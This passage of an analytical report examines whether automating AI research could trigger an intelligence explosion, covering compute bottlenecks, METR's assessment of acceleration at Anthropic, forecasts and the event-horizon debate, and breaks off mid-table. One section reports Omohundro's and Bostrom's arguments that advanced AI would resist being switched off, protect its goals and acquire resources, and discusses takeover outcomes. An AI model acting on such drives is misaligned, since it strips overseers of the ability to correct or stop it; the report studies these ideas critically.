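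This argument works well against Good's picture of one brilliant machine designing the next. It is weaker against the loop envisioned in 2026, in which millions of AI workers inside a company would have access to its code, its chips and one another's results, and so would form a society of sorts. But Chollet's point about the environment still holds. Chan and colleagues note that AI agents can quickly test whether a change to AI software helped, while in biology they might have to wait for slow, noisy and expensive experiments. They also cite a forecast that the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to sustain even the current pace of progress after 2028. Synthetic data has helped most in mathematics and coding, where a computer can check the answers. An acceleration might therefore stay confined to fields where results can be checked quickly.

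#### Chips for experiments

AI researchers test ideas by training models, and millions of automated researchers would have to share the same chips. They might compensate by choosing their experiments more carefully. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If σ is above 1, enough researchers can make up for any shortage of chips, but if it is below 1, the supply of chips limits research effort however many researchers there are.

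Suppose a laboratory splits its research spending equally between labour and experiments, and then gets unlimited free labour but no more chips. If σ is 0, its research effort can't rise at all. If σ is 0.5, it can at most double, and if σ is 0.9, it can rise at most 512-fold.

Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure σ in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*. They used 27 company-years of data on wages, staff, chip prices and computing power at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 to see how the mix of inputs changed with prices. As chips became much cheaper relative to researchers, the companies bought far more computing power per researcher. From this they estimated σ at 2.58, which would mean labour and chips can easily replace each other.

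They then assumed that the useful unit is an experiment near the size of the best current model, since larger models may require larger experiments. These experiments grew so fast that each became more expensive relative to a researcher. If labour could easily replace experiments, one would expect researchers' share of the spending to rise, but it fell. This version gave an estimate of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0, which would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

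Neither estimate is very reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on computing power for research, so they assumed it was a third of the computing power for training at every company in every year. That assumption makes the number of frontier-sized experiments constant, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The first estimate fell below the threshold, to 0.89, when they priced chips differently.

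At exactly 1, between the two cases, experiments weaken the loop without capping it. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* assumes this case in the rough correction that put every estimate of r below 1. The correction divides r by three because it gives experiments two-thirds of the weight.

Laboratories could escape the problem if small experiments predicted the results of large ones. If a test at a thousandth of full size is informative enough, a laboratory can run a thousand times as many. A one-off gain would only postpone the bottleneck, so AI researchers would have to keep getting better at extrapolating. Chan and colleagues think this is plausible, and they rightly say that nobody has the data to settle it. σ could also change. In a forum discussion, Whitfill suggested that an explosion might start but die out once σ fell below 1. Forethought's *Will Compute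 Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes researchers at Epoch AI, who likewise say that the strength of the bottleneck determines how many orders of magnitude an acceleration could last, and that they know of no good estimate of it.

#### Ideas that pay only at scale

Chips may also limit the value of a good idea. By an earlier estimate, better algorithms made training language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find out where this gain came from, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, removed well-known innovations from a small model and measured how much more computation it then needed to perform equally well. Those innovations accounted for less than a tenfold gain, and others from the literature for less than another tenfold, which leaves most of the 22,000-fold gain unexplained.

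Two changes that help more in larger training runs seem to fill most of the gap. One is the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which replaced an older design called the LSTM. In experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, the transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at a modest level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a higher one. The other change is a better balance between a model's size and the amount of text it learns from. Extrapolated to 2023 computing budgets, these two changes make up 88% of the gains the team could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale. For someone training small models throughout, algorithms may have improved only about twentyfold.

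If this is right, much of the progress that estimates of r attribute to researchers is due to chips, as Chan and colleagues suspected. But this extrapolates very far from small experiments. The largest transformer in them had 29 million parameters (adjustable numbers), a tiny fraction of what a leading model has. The study also leaves out reinforcement learning and everything else that came after 2023. Another explanation, from Cunningham and colleagues, is that companies may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they planned to scale up and had little reason to look for others. This is plausible, but nobody has tested it.

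A company that stopped adding chips today would still have a large stock of them. It could use any algorithm that works at today's largest scale, and would lose only those that need a larger one. The findings of Gundlach and colleagues are a good reason to lower estimates of r, but they don't show that software progress would stop.

#### Work that only people can do

The other possible bottleneck is human labour. *Efficiency vs Capability* divides AI research into tasks that AI can do and tasks that only people can do, and neither can make up for a lack of the other. If AI becomes more efficient but no more versatile, the human tasks limit progress, while greater versatility without greater efficiency means the same chips have to cover more work. An explosion needs both kinds of progress, each with returns above 1.

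The paper's central estimate for versatility is 3.45, with a 95% interval of 0.60 to 8.22. It combines the growth of the time horizon with the spread of task lengths in METR's tests, which implies that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work still left to people. In simulations across the published range of each input, both conditions held in 49% of cases. Efficiency alone fell short in 37%, and versatility alone in 7%. The ranges only reflect how far existing estimates disagree, so the 49% is not the probability of an explosion. The calculation assumes that a task's length is a good guide to its difficulty for AI, but AI might be able to do a month of coding before it can make a short decision about which research programme to abandon. The calculation also leaves out chips for experiments.

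*When does automating AI research produce explosive growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) reaches a compatible result and covers hardware as well as software. Chan and colleagues summarize it as finding that sufficiently fast automation in both fields could produce an explosion even if some tasks stay hard to automate. The mathematics, which Cunningham and colleagues adapt, adds several feedback loops together. For example, better AI earns more money, which buys chips and data that make AI better still. A software loop slightly too weak to accelerate by itself could therefore accelerate when combined with the others, though more slowly, because chips take time to build. This shows what is possible in principle, but Chan and colleagues acknowledge that they have no data on which tasks will stay hard to automate.

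### What the objections rule out

The objections to infinite growth succeed. Physical limits, a minimum generation time, or any lasting bottleneck is enough to rule it out. Chan and colleagues themselves write that r must eventually fall below 1, but this doesn't weaken their argument because it doesn't require infinite growth.

The same objections count against a large but finite jump only if the limits come early. Thorstad mostly shows that growth would slow at some point. That is a strong reply to anyone who expects intelligence to keep accelerating through many orders of magnitude, as his opponents did, but a weak one to someone who expects software to improve a few hundredfold first. Whether software could improve that much depends on where the limit lies, and the evidence on σ allows it to be almost anywhere. An r below 1 would rule out self-sustaining acceleration but still allow a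 burst when the automated workforce first arrives.

Very little of this evidence suggests that there would be no acceleration at all. That would require extra research labour to be nearly useless without extra chips, or AI to be unable to supply that labour. Chan and colleagues try to rule out the first possibility by pointing out that progress would slow dramatically if companies had a tenth of their researchers. But losing researchers could slow progress even if adding them wouldn't speed it up, because the extra researchers might be of no use without more experiments. However, the main evidence that AI research works this way is Whitfill and Wu's second estimate, which relies on 27 observations and for which they had to assume that the number of experiments was constant.

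## What measurements and experts say in 2026

Most published estimates of r, the returns to research effort, come from years when people did nearly all AI research. By 2026 AI systems were doing a good deal of it, so researchers could study the feedback loop itself by measuring how fast one company's models improve, how much of its work AI does, and how long a task AI can finish alone.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

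METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the closest outside look so far. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from mid-August to late October, with a team equivalent to about 2.5 full-time staff. The team held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens.

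The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

This figure depends a good deal on the method. METR's other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1, which is hardly an acceleration, to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would probably make 1.9 an overestimate, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Overall, METR estimates "around twice", but would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3.

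METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to AI, and thinks other factors contributed in late 2025. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

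Outsiders can check very little of this. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, because it said this information could help other developers. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but readers have to take that on trust too. Even the benchmark trend is hard to see from outside. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the released models alone could be read as showing one jump, at Claude Mythos, with no other change of pace. Scores from unreleased models make the acceleration clearer.

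Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public when the assessment appeared, so it had a reason to look fast. However, its August report had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version, which METR read for a separate review (2026), had a central estimate just below two. Anthropic had therefore been more modest in public than in private, which makes it less likely that it invented the doubling for investors. There is fairly good evidence of some acceleration on well-specified tasks, but the evidence for its exact size, and for AI's share of it, is mostly METR's word.

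### How much faster the researchers would have to be

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers much more than twofold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

Suppose that chips and software used to contribute equally, with one unit of progress each per year. To double total progress to four units while chips keep growing at the old rate, software has to supply three, so it must improve three times as fast. But software progress needs experiments as well as researchers. If the two matter equally and the chips for experiments grow no faster than before, research labour has to rise ninefold, the square of three. Cotra's range is fourfold to ninefold, which she raises to about tenfold because faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff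 informally report a gain of about twelvefold.

The result depends heavily on the starting figure. If it is METR's 1.4 instead of 2, then by the same steps software would need to improve only 1.8 times as fast and labour to rise only about 3.2-fold. The squaring also relies on the uncertain assumption that researchers can partly make up for a lack of experiments.

The staff's twelvefold figure is weak confirmation, because people are bad at judging how much AI helps them. In 2025 Becker, Rush, Barnes and Rein of METR ran a randomized trial in which experienced open-source developers did some tasks with AI tools and some without. The developers took 19% longer with the tools, but believed afterwards that the tools had made them faster. The slowdown is now out of date, since the trial used tools from early 2025. By February 2026 METR was presenting new data on how AI speeds up developers. In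 a METR survey published in May, technical workers put their own gain at 1.4 to 2 times, but they may have misjudged it as the developers in the trial did.

Counting code avoids that error but can overstate productivity gains. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers each merged about eight times as much code per day as in earlier years. Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". METR researcher Kwa (2026) argues that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, every standard economic model still implies that coding agents have more than doubled researchers' output. Others at METR disagree, and it is a big assumption that the new code is as good.

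### Whether the acceleration can sustain itself

Research that has doubled in pace won't necessarily keep accelerating. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues tried to work out how much each improvement in AI would have to help research for the acceleration to sustain itself.

They start from the finding that doubling effective compute, through either chips or better software, adds about 4.5 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. They also set r at 1, because research effort and software efficiency had each been roughly tripling every year. With r at 1, the loop sustains itself only if doubling software efficiency at least doubles research effort. A 4.5-point gain would therefore have to at least double research effort, which comes to about 15% per point. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would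 have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

To estimate the actual gain, they compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. The two models differ by 16 points. In April 2026, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude had made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded, which is below the threshold.

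The true average was probably lower still. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure very likely too high. So does Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, which explains that, taken literally, the figure means Anthropic would be as well off without AI if every technical employee did four hours of work in each hour, meetings included. Labour is also only one input to research, so a fourfold gain in labour raises total research effort less than fourfold.

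But 9% is an average over more than a year, and the loop depends on the value of the next point. Cunningham and colleagues think that value is rising, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If Anthropic's staff really went from a fourfold to a twelvefold gain, and the newer models scored less than about seven points higher, the latest points were worth more than 15% each. That calculation relies on two self-reports, so it suggests that the threshold might be close but doesn't establish that Anthropic has crossed it.

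The threshold is uncertain too. It would fall to about 11% if r were 1.39 and rise to about 22% if r were 0.69. So METR's doubling and the 9% estimate don't contradict each other. AI could have doubled Anthropic's pace through a loop that is still too weak to keep accelerating without more chips and people.

### How much of the work AI does

Anthropic also publishes an index of how far it has automated its own research. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reported Anthropic's figure of 26% for August 2026. The share had been below 1% early in the year. "Leads" means that AI does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. According to the Chinese news site Ifeng (2026), in *Anthropic: Claude Already Leads 26% of Internal AI R&D Work*, Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from work records, Slack messages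 and other documents, and sorted them into 378 categories. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude graded the level of automation on a scale developed by Epoch AI, from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but none of it was fully autonomous.

Part of the rise from 1% to 26% may come from how the index works. A task counts only once Claude goes from collaborating on it to leading it, so a modest improvement across many tasks can make a large share of them count at once. Another weakness is that Claude grades its own role. The index also doesn't measure how much faster research goes. If AI made a quarter of the work instantaneous and did nothing for the rest, research would go only a third faster.

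In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but people still set priorities, judge results and decide whether to scale up a system.

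A follow-up in November, *The jagged frontier*, gave more detail about what the agents can and can't do. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents completed, without help, 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs finished models. So an "intern" that can do some tasks lasting days still fails at more than half of those lasting an afternoon. Some OpenAI researchers use up to $23,000 worth of computing a day on the agents, which shows that they expect the agents to help, but not how much faster research goes.

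### Longer tasks

The best-known measure of this kind is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced it in March 2025, when the best models managed about an hour and the horizon had been doubling every seven months over the long run. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months and reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

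Two reanalyses suggest that the trend is more reliable than the individual numbers. METR had treated the time a person needs for each task as exactly known. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in those times and found that doubling times changed by less than 10%, but that a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) examined 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that two-minute tasks are nearly as hard for AI as thirty-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. This makes some of the earlier growth less impressive, but it doesn't explain the recent growth, because the leading models had passed thirty minutes by early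 2025.

The more serious doubt is whether the horizon applies to real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations from METR's trend with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated task length was 33 times the length observed at OpenAI and 41 times the length observed at Google. OpenAI's internal figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predict. Some of the gap may come from which tasks staff choose to hand over, and Naam used extrapolated horizons, not METR's own measurements, but these caveats probably don't explain a 33-fold difference. The "27 hours" figure is best understood as a result on tidy tasks with clear answers, and it would be a mistake to plan as if an AI agent could take over any three days of a researcher's work.

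### Work that a program cannot check

Cunningham and colleagues draw a distinction that could help explain the uneven results. *Narrow* capabilities help AI improve its own algorithms, while *broad* capabilities matter for the rest of the economy. A self-improvement loop needs only the narrow kind. AI could rapidly get better at writing faster code and choosing training settings, and this could speed up the next round of the same work. Meanwhile, it might get better at running a company or planning a drug trial no faster than before. AI might then solve one old mathematical problem after another while progress in less self-contained fields hardly sped up.

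Most of the evidence of acceleration comes from narrow tasks. METR's doubling applies to well-specified tasks. Epoch AI found acceleration on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warns that it may not extend to work that is harder to check. Salvaggio explains that this is to be expected because companies now train models by having them attempt problems whose answers a program can verify, then reinforcing the kind of text that led to correct answers. The gains are real, and Salvaggio accepts that they include code. But he argues that they don't show that models are advancing in everything else they would need to improve themselves, such as choosing a different approach.

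He cites an experiment from the summer of 2026 that tested this directly. The experimenters took research questions from unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. AI agents had to design a study for each question, run it and evaluate the results without seeing the paper. The researchers who wrote the papers graded the agents' work. The agents handled the engineering but failed at nearly everything else. They ignored feedback and kept going after an approach had clearly failed. The experimenters concluded that agents "can't hill-climb their way into choosing a set of candidate hypotheses", meaning that improving a score step by step doesn't teach an agent which ideas to test.

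Using unpublished papers ensured that the agents could not have memorized the answers. But the graders had already answered each question their own way, and may have graded an agent harshly for using a different approach. METR's November tests support the same conclusion as the experiment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

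Some evidence supports the other side. When Anthropic compared Claude with human researchers on decisions in AI research, Claude Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025. Making a decision within a project is probably easier than choosing the project, but it does take judgment. Cunningham and colleagues also note that a narrow system might discover something with broad effects, such as an algorithm that lets models learn from far fewer examples.

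The failures are strong evidence that AI cannot yet run a research programme alone. They are much weaker evidence against METR's finding, because Anthropic's researchers supplied the judgment themselves while AI did more of the other work. How far that arrangement can go depends on how much of AI research is judgment, which nobody has measured.

### What experts expect

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, nine were at universities, and the rest came from other companies and nonprofits. Twenty of the 25 named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Most described the same path, from coding assistants to systems that do AI research on their own, but disagreed about what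 would come after. University researchers were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies.

The 20 out of 25 figure does not mean that 80% of AI researchers agree. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, many of whom they found by searching for papers on terms such as "intelligence explosion" or through contacts in an AI-safety training programme. People who take the subject seriously were more likely to be invited and probably more likely to accept. The split between companies and universities is more informative, but it has two plausible explanations. One is that company researchers see unreleased models and internal data, which METR's assessment suggests show a faster pace. The other is that they chose to work at places that expect rapid progress, and have money and reputation at stake in it.

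Published forecasts cover different questions, so they seem to disagree by decades. METR ran a small forecasting study in 2025. Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, Dwarkesh Patel hosts a podcast on AI, and Ege Erdil is an AI researcher who expects slower progress than Patel does. The Forecasting Research Institute polls specialists and "superforecasters", people with strong records of predicting world events.

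| Forecaster | Date | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's 2025 study | August 2025 | Will growth in effective compute (chips times software efficiency) triple by 2029? | Median chance: 20% (experts), 8% (superforecasters) |
| Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | When will AI outdo 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming it happens this century? | Median year: 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters) |
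| Clark | May 2026 | Will an AI system be able to build its own successor unaided by the end of 2028? | 60% chance |
| Patel | November 2026 | When will AI match the best human experts in every field? | By 2030 |
| Erdil | November 2026 | Will an intelligence explosion produce AI better than any human expert before 2029? | About 20% chance |

Clark's question is about an ability that a system could have without setting off an intelligence explosion. Erdil's requires both an explosion and a very high level of skill at the end of it. The Forecasting Research Institute's requires success in *every* desk job, so one profession that is hard to automate could delay the date by years. Someone who expects the acceleration to stay narrow could, without contradiction, predict automated AI research in 2029 and the institute's milestone in the 2040s.

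Patel's forecast does conflict with that of the institute's panel, because the best experts in every field include those in desk jobs. Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, he cites AI's rapid progress in mathematics as a major reason for changing his mind. That progress is a good reason to expect AI research to speed up, since much of that research consists of code and measurable results. It is a weaker reason to expect AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030, because a proof is about the easiest kind of expert work to check. The panel answered before METR's assessment appeared, and its members might give earlier dates now.

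In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil gives 2040 as a median date for full automation, but still sees about a one in five chance of an intelligence explosion within roughly two years. A foundation that looked only at the median would miss this substantial near-term risk.

Some well-informed forecasters have recently underestimated how much AI would speed up progress. Mowshowitz notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. This is a reason to give less weight to predictions made before the autumn of 2026, including the institute's, though one surprise about one company does not show that every forecast is too slow.

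## Whether an explosion would make the future unpredictable

Forecasts of when AI will outdo human experts don't cover what happens afterwards, and according to the event-horizon claim, nobody can know. People inside AI companies still use the image. One researcher whom Field and colleagues interviewed in 2025 called the singularity "an event horizon" and could not picture a world with a system that improves itself so quickly. If the claim is true, it is hard to act on, because people who can foresee nothing about a future cannot tell which actions would improve it.

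### The argument that only an equal could predict

Vinge came to the claim through science fiction. Writers who tried to extrapolate technology carefully had run into "an opaque wall across the future". They had once placed the unknowable millions of years ahead, but by 1993 even interplanetary empires seemed unknowable. Vinge attributed this to the coming of superhuman minds, which would differ from human minds in more than speed. He doubted that a dog's mind, run at very high speed for the equivalent of a thousand years, would reach a single human insight. The superhuman minds he imagined could copy and merge parts of themselves and grow or shrink to fit a problem. He thought good and evil, as people understand them, would not apply to such beings.

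This is an analogy, not a proof. Yudkowsky makes a tighter argument in a 2007 post on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute blog, where he says that to know where the chess computer Deep Blue would move, you would have to play at Deep Blue's level. LessWrong's *Event Horizon Thesis* generalizes this to superintelligence. If you could always predict what a superintelligence would do, you would be a superintelligence yourself, since you could do whatever you predicted. Because you are not one, you can't always predict what it would do.

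That argument is sound, but it shows only that we can't predict every act of a smarter mind. Even a beginner can predict Deep Blue's next move when only one move is legal. The conclusion that we can't predict anything a smarter mind does needs a further premise, and Vinge's essay doesn't contain one.

Vinge did not consistently claim that the future after the singularity would be literally unknowable. The same essay lists things that might happen then, including human extinction and lives that last as long as the universe. The economist Robin Hanson debated the point with him by email and reported in *Singularity* (1998) that he was mostly satisfied Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable". Vinge refined the phrase to "qualitatively less understandable".

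Hanson also doubted the comparison behind this weaker version. Vinge had written that people would understand posthumans about as well as goldfish understand people. In 1998 comments reprinted in *A critical discussion of Vinge's singularity concept* (Brin, Broderick and colleagues, 2013), Hanson replies that goldfish fail to understand us because they can't think abstractly at all. People can, so someone could probably explain to us any new concepts a better mind required. This is a good reply to the idea that we would never understand posthumans, but it helps less with prediction, because an explanation that comes after the event is no use to someone who has to decide beforehand.

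### What a chess spectator can predict

A spectator who barely knows the rules of chess can't predict a master's next move against an amateur, but can be about 99% sure who will win if the gap between the players' ratings is large enough.

In blog posts from 2008, Yudkowsky added a stand-in to the example, who picks moves at random, choosing each with the probability the spectator gives to the master playing it. The spectator is as unsure of the stand-in's next move as of the master's, but expects the master to win and the stand-in to lose. So the spectator knows something about where the master's moves lead that doesn't come from predicting each move.

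Yudkowsky accepts that a superintelligence would surprise us, but he rejects the strong form of the event horizon. The reply, as given on LessWrong, is that if we can predict a superintelligence's goals, we can predict that it will probably achieve them, even if we have no idea how. Yudkowsky concluded that an AI whose goals conflict with ours would probably get its way, while an AI with goals that are good for people, which he called Friendly AI, would probably do good by methods its designers never thought of.

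The spectator's forecast depends on conditions that might not hold after an explosion. The game has to reward skill, because even a superintelligence can't beat a careful child at noughts and crosses. The opponent also has to be much weaker. A world with several superintelligences that want different things would be more like a match between two masters, where the spectator knows only that no amateur will win. Above all, the spectator has to know what the master wants, because the 99% forecast is worthless if the master has taken a bribe to lose.

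### Aims that most advanced agents might share

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that some of a superintelligence's behaviour would be predictable, even though nobody knows what goals it would have. A machine whose only goal is to win at chess would have a reason to prevent anyone from switching it off, because it would then win no more games. It would also have a reason to protect that goal, because it would win fewer games if someone gave it a different one. More computing power would help it play better, and so would money to buy it. Nobody needs to program these aims, because they follow from almost any goal. Omohundro expected them in every sufficiently advanced system unless its designers took specific steps against them.

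Bostrom gave the idea a more general form in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He argued that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, so we can't infer a machine's goals from its intelligence. But he also argued that some means serve so many goals that most intelligent agents would pursue them. He listed five: staying in existence, keeping one's goals unchanged, becoming smarter, improving one's technology and acquiring resources. Bostrom also described easier ways to predict what a machine would do. Designers who succeed in giving a system a goal know what that goal is, and a computer copy of a human brain would probably inherit human motives.

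Critics have disputed the inference that a machine will pursue whatever would be useful to it. The physicist Michael Nielsen, in comments that Brin and colleagues reprint, remarks that Richard Feynman never ran for president. Very intelligent beings may not care to run other people's lives, or may prefer some niche that humans don't occupy. Bostrom could answer that Feynman had many wants that competed for his time, while a machine with a single open-ended goal can always use more resources. That is a fair reply, but it limits the prediction to machines that pursue open-ended goals over long periods. The prediction wouldn't apply, for example, to a translation system that stops after finishing one document.

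The inference can fail even for an agent with such a goal. An AI among stronger rivals might do best by staying small and cooperative. Bostrom allowed for cases like this, noting that an agent whose goals are visible to others might change them to become a more trusted partner. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow asked what rational agents would tend to choose if their desires were random. He found a bias toward keeping their desires, leaving less to chance and making choices that leave more options later, but none toward the rest of Bostrom's list, which includes acquiring resources.

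Omohundro and Bostrom therefore identified tendencies, such as resistance to being switched off, that are worth testing for, especially in systems that pursue long-term goals. But these tendencies are not enough to forecast what a superintelligence would do, and Bostrom was much too confident when he commented in 1998 that one would spread through space in a sphere at a substantial fraction of the speed of light.

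### Details, outcomes and the effects of present acts

"Unpredictable" can apply to the details of what happens, to the outcome, or to whether something people do now would help or harm. It is possible to predict one of these without being able to predict another. A doctor may not know whether a patient will have a stroke, but knows that lower blood pressure makes one less likely. Conversely, a chess spectator can be certain that an amateur will lose to a much stronger player, but unable to say which of two moves would delay the loss longer.

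Vinge's argument works for details. If a superintelligence designs a new kind of engine, nobody today can draw it.

The claim that an explosion would make the future unpredictable is only partly right about outcomes. Nielsen points out that a prediction doesn't have to be certain. Nobody knew before the 1996 American election that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but the available information made it very probable. Some outcomes after an explosion are improbable whatever goals the machines have. As far as anyone knows, no intelligence could send signals faster than light, and computer scientists have proved that certain problems have no efficient solution. These limits still allow both extinction and a golden age, and narrowing the range requires knowing what the machines would be trying to do. Even that may not be enough. Bostrom noted in 1998 that it might be hard to work out what a universe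 arranged for the greatest possible pleasure would look like.

Anyone deciding what to do about AI needs to know what effects their choices will have, and Vinge admitted that these are hard to foresee. He compared humanity to someone who can start an avalanche, setting the initial conditions but perhaps unable to tell what "the right guiding nudge" is. For example, he had hoped that using computers to raise human intelligence would be clearly safer than building AI, but a reviewer pointed out that this could create "a rather sinister elite". Vinge also came to suspect that a mind built from scratch might be gentler than one that had inherited our competitive instincts. By the end of his essay, he was sure only that people should consider projects to raise human intelligence.

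### A call to action that undercuts itself

People who adopt the singularity framing conclude that they should work to make the explosion go well. Bostrom pointed out in 1998 that this conclusion conflicts with the idea of an event horizon. If we can't know what the world will be like after the singularity, he argued, we have no reason to try to bring the singularity about in a desirable way, because we can't anticipate how our actions would affect that world.

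A distinction from the philosopher Hilary Greaves makes this objection precise. In *Cluelessness* (2016), she begins with small acts that have enormous unforeseeable effects. Helping a stranger across the road delays a few drivers, which changes when people meet and eventually which children are born. One of their descendants might become a tyrant or prevent a war. But we have exactly as much reason to expect this from helping as from not helping, so the possibilities cancel out and we can decide based on the stranger's safety. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness, and she thinks it is harmless.

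Complex cluelessness is a worse problem. It arises when there is some reason to think one act would tend to have much better long-run effects, some reason to think the alternative would, and no clear way to weigh these reasons against each other. Greaves's example is charity that saves children from malaria. The extra lives change the size of future populations, and there are serious arguments both that this is good and that it is bad. These arguments don't cancel out, because they appeal to different considerations and aren't symmetrical.

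Suppose a foundation is choosing whether to fund hiring audits or research on controlling very capable AI. If the future after an intelligence explosion is absolutely unpredictable, then for every story in which the research saves the world, there is an equally plausible one in which it ruins it. The foundation should therefore ignore what happens after the explosion and fund whatever does more foreseeable good, which is probably the audits. Taken literally, then, the event-horizon claim removes the explosion from the decision, which defeats the framing's purpose of using the explosion to guide choices about AI.

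If the weaker claim is right, and the future would be much harder to understand, the foundation may face complex cluelessness. Better control methods could prevent a disaster, but they could also lead companies to deploy dangerous systems sooner, or give great power to whoever controls those systems. Suppose the research would do 1,000 units of good if it helped and 1,000 units of harm if it backfired, while the audits reliably do 1 unit of good. If the research is equally likely to help or backfire, the audits are the better choice. If its chance of helping is 50.05%, the two are equally good in expectation. At 55%, the research is expected to do 100 times as much good as the audits, and at 45% it is expected to do 100 units of harm. A foundation that can say only that the chance is somewhere between 45% and 55% therefore can't tell which option is better.

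Given this objection, the strong form of the event-horizon claim is not a reason to act. But the objection doesn't rule out every concern about an explosion. Many people who are concerned, including Yudkowsky and Bostrom, think they can foresee something important about it. Their case depends on how much they can really foresee, and the effects of some acts are easier to judge than others. There is a serious argument that research on controlling AI might backfire, but it is hard to think of an equally serious one that training hospital staff to work through a computer failure would make an explosion go worse.

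### Keeping options open

One way to act without a forecast is to choose measures that do acceptably well in many futures, or that leave more choices for later. RAND, an American policy research institute, has developed this approach for governments in the most detail. *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era* (Mazarr and Agachi, November 2025) compares six model strategies and ends with several "no-regret steps". RAND's 2026 report *A U.S. Strategy to Secure Geopolitical Advantage on an Uncertain Path to Superintelligence* recommends a strategy called "Freedom of Action".

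According to Clark's (2026) summary in *Import AI 473*, the report sets out seven possible strategies for the United States, and the best choice depends on five things nobody knows yet. The strategies include letting markets drive development, a verified global halt, developing superintelligence jointly with China, and destroying foreign AI programmes by force. The bleakest is to build scattered, self-sufficient settlements in the hope that some people survive.

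| Unknown | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Is serious danger close? | Buy time and build defences | The case for faster development is stronger |
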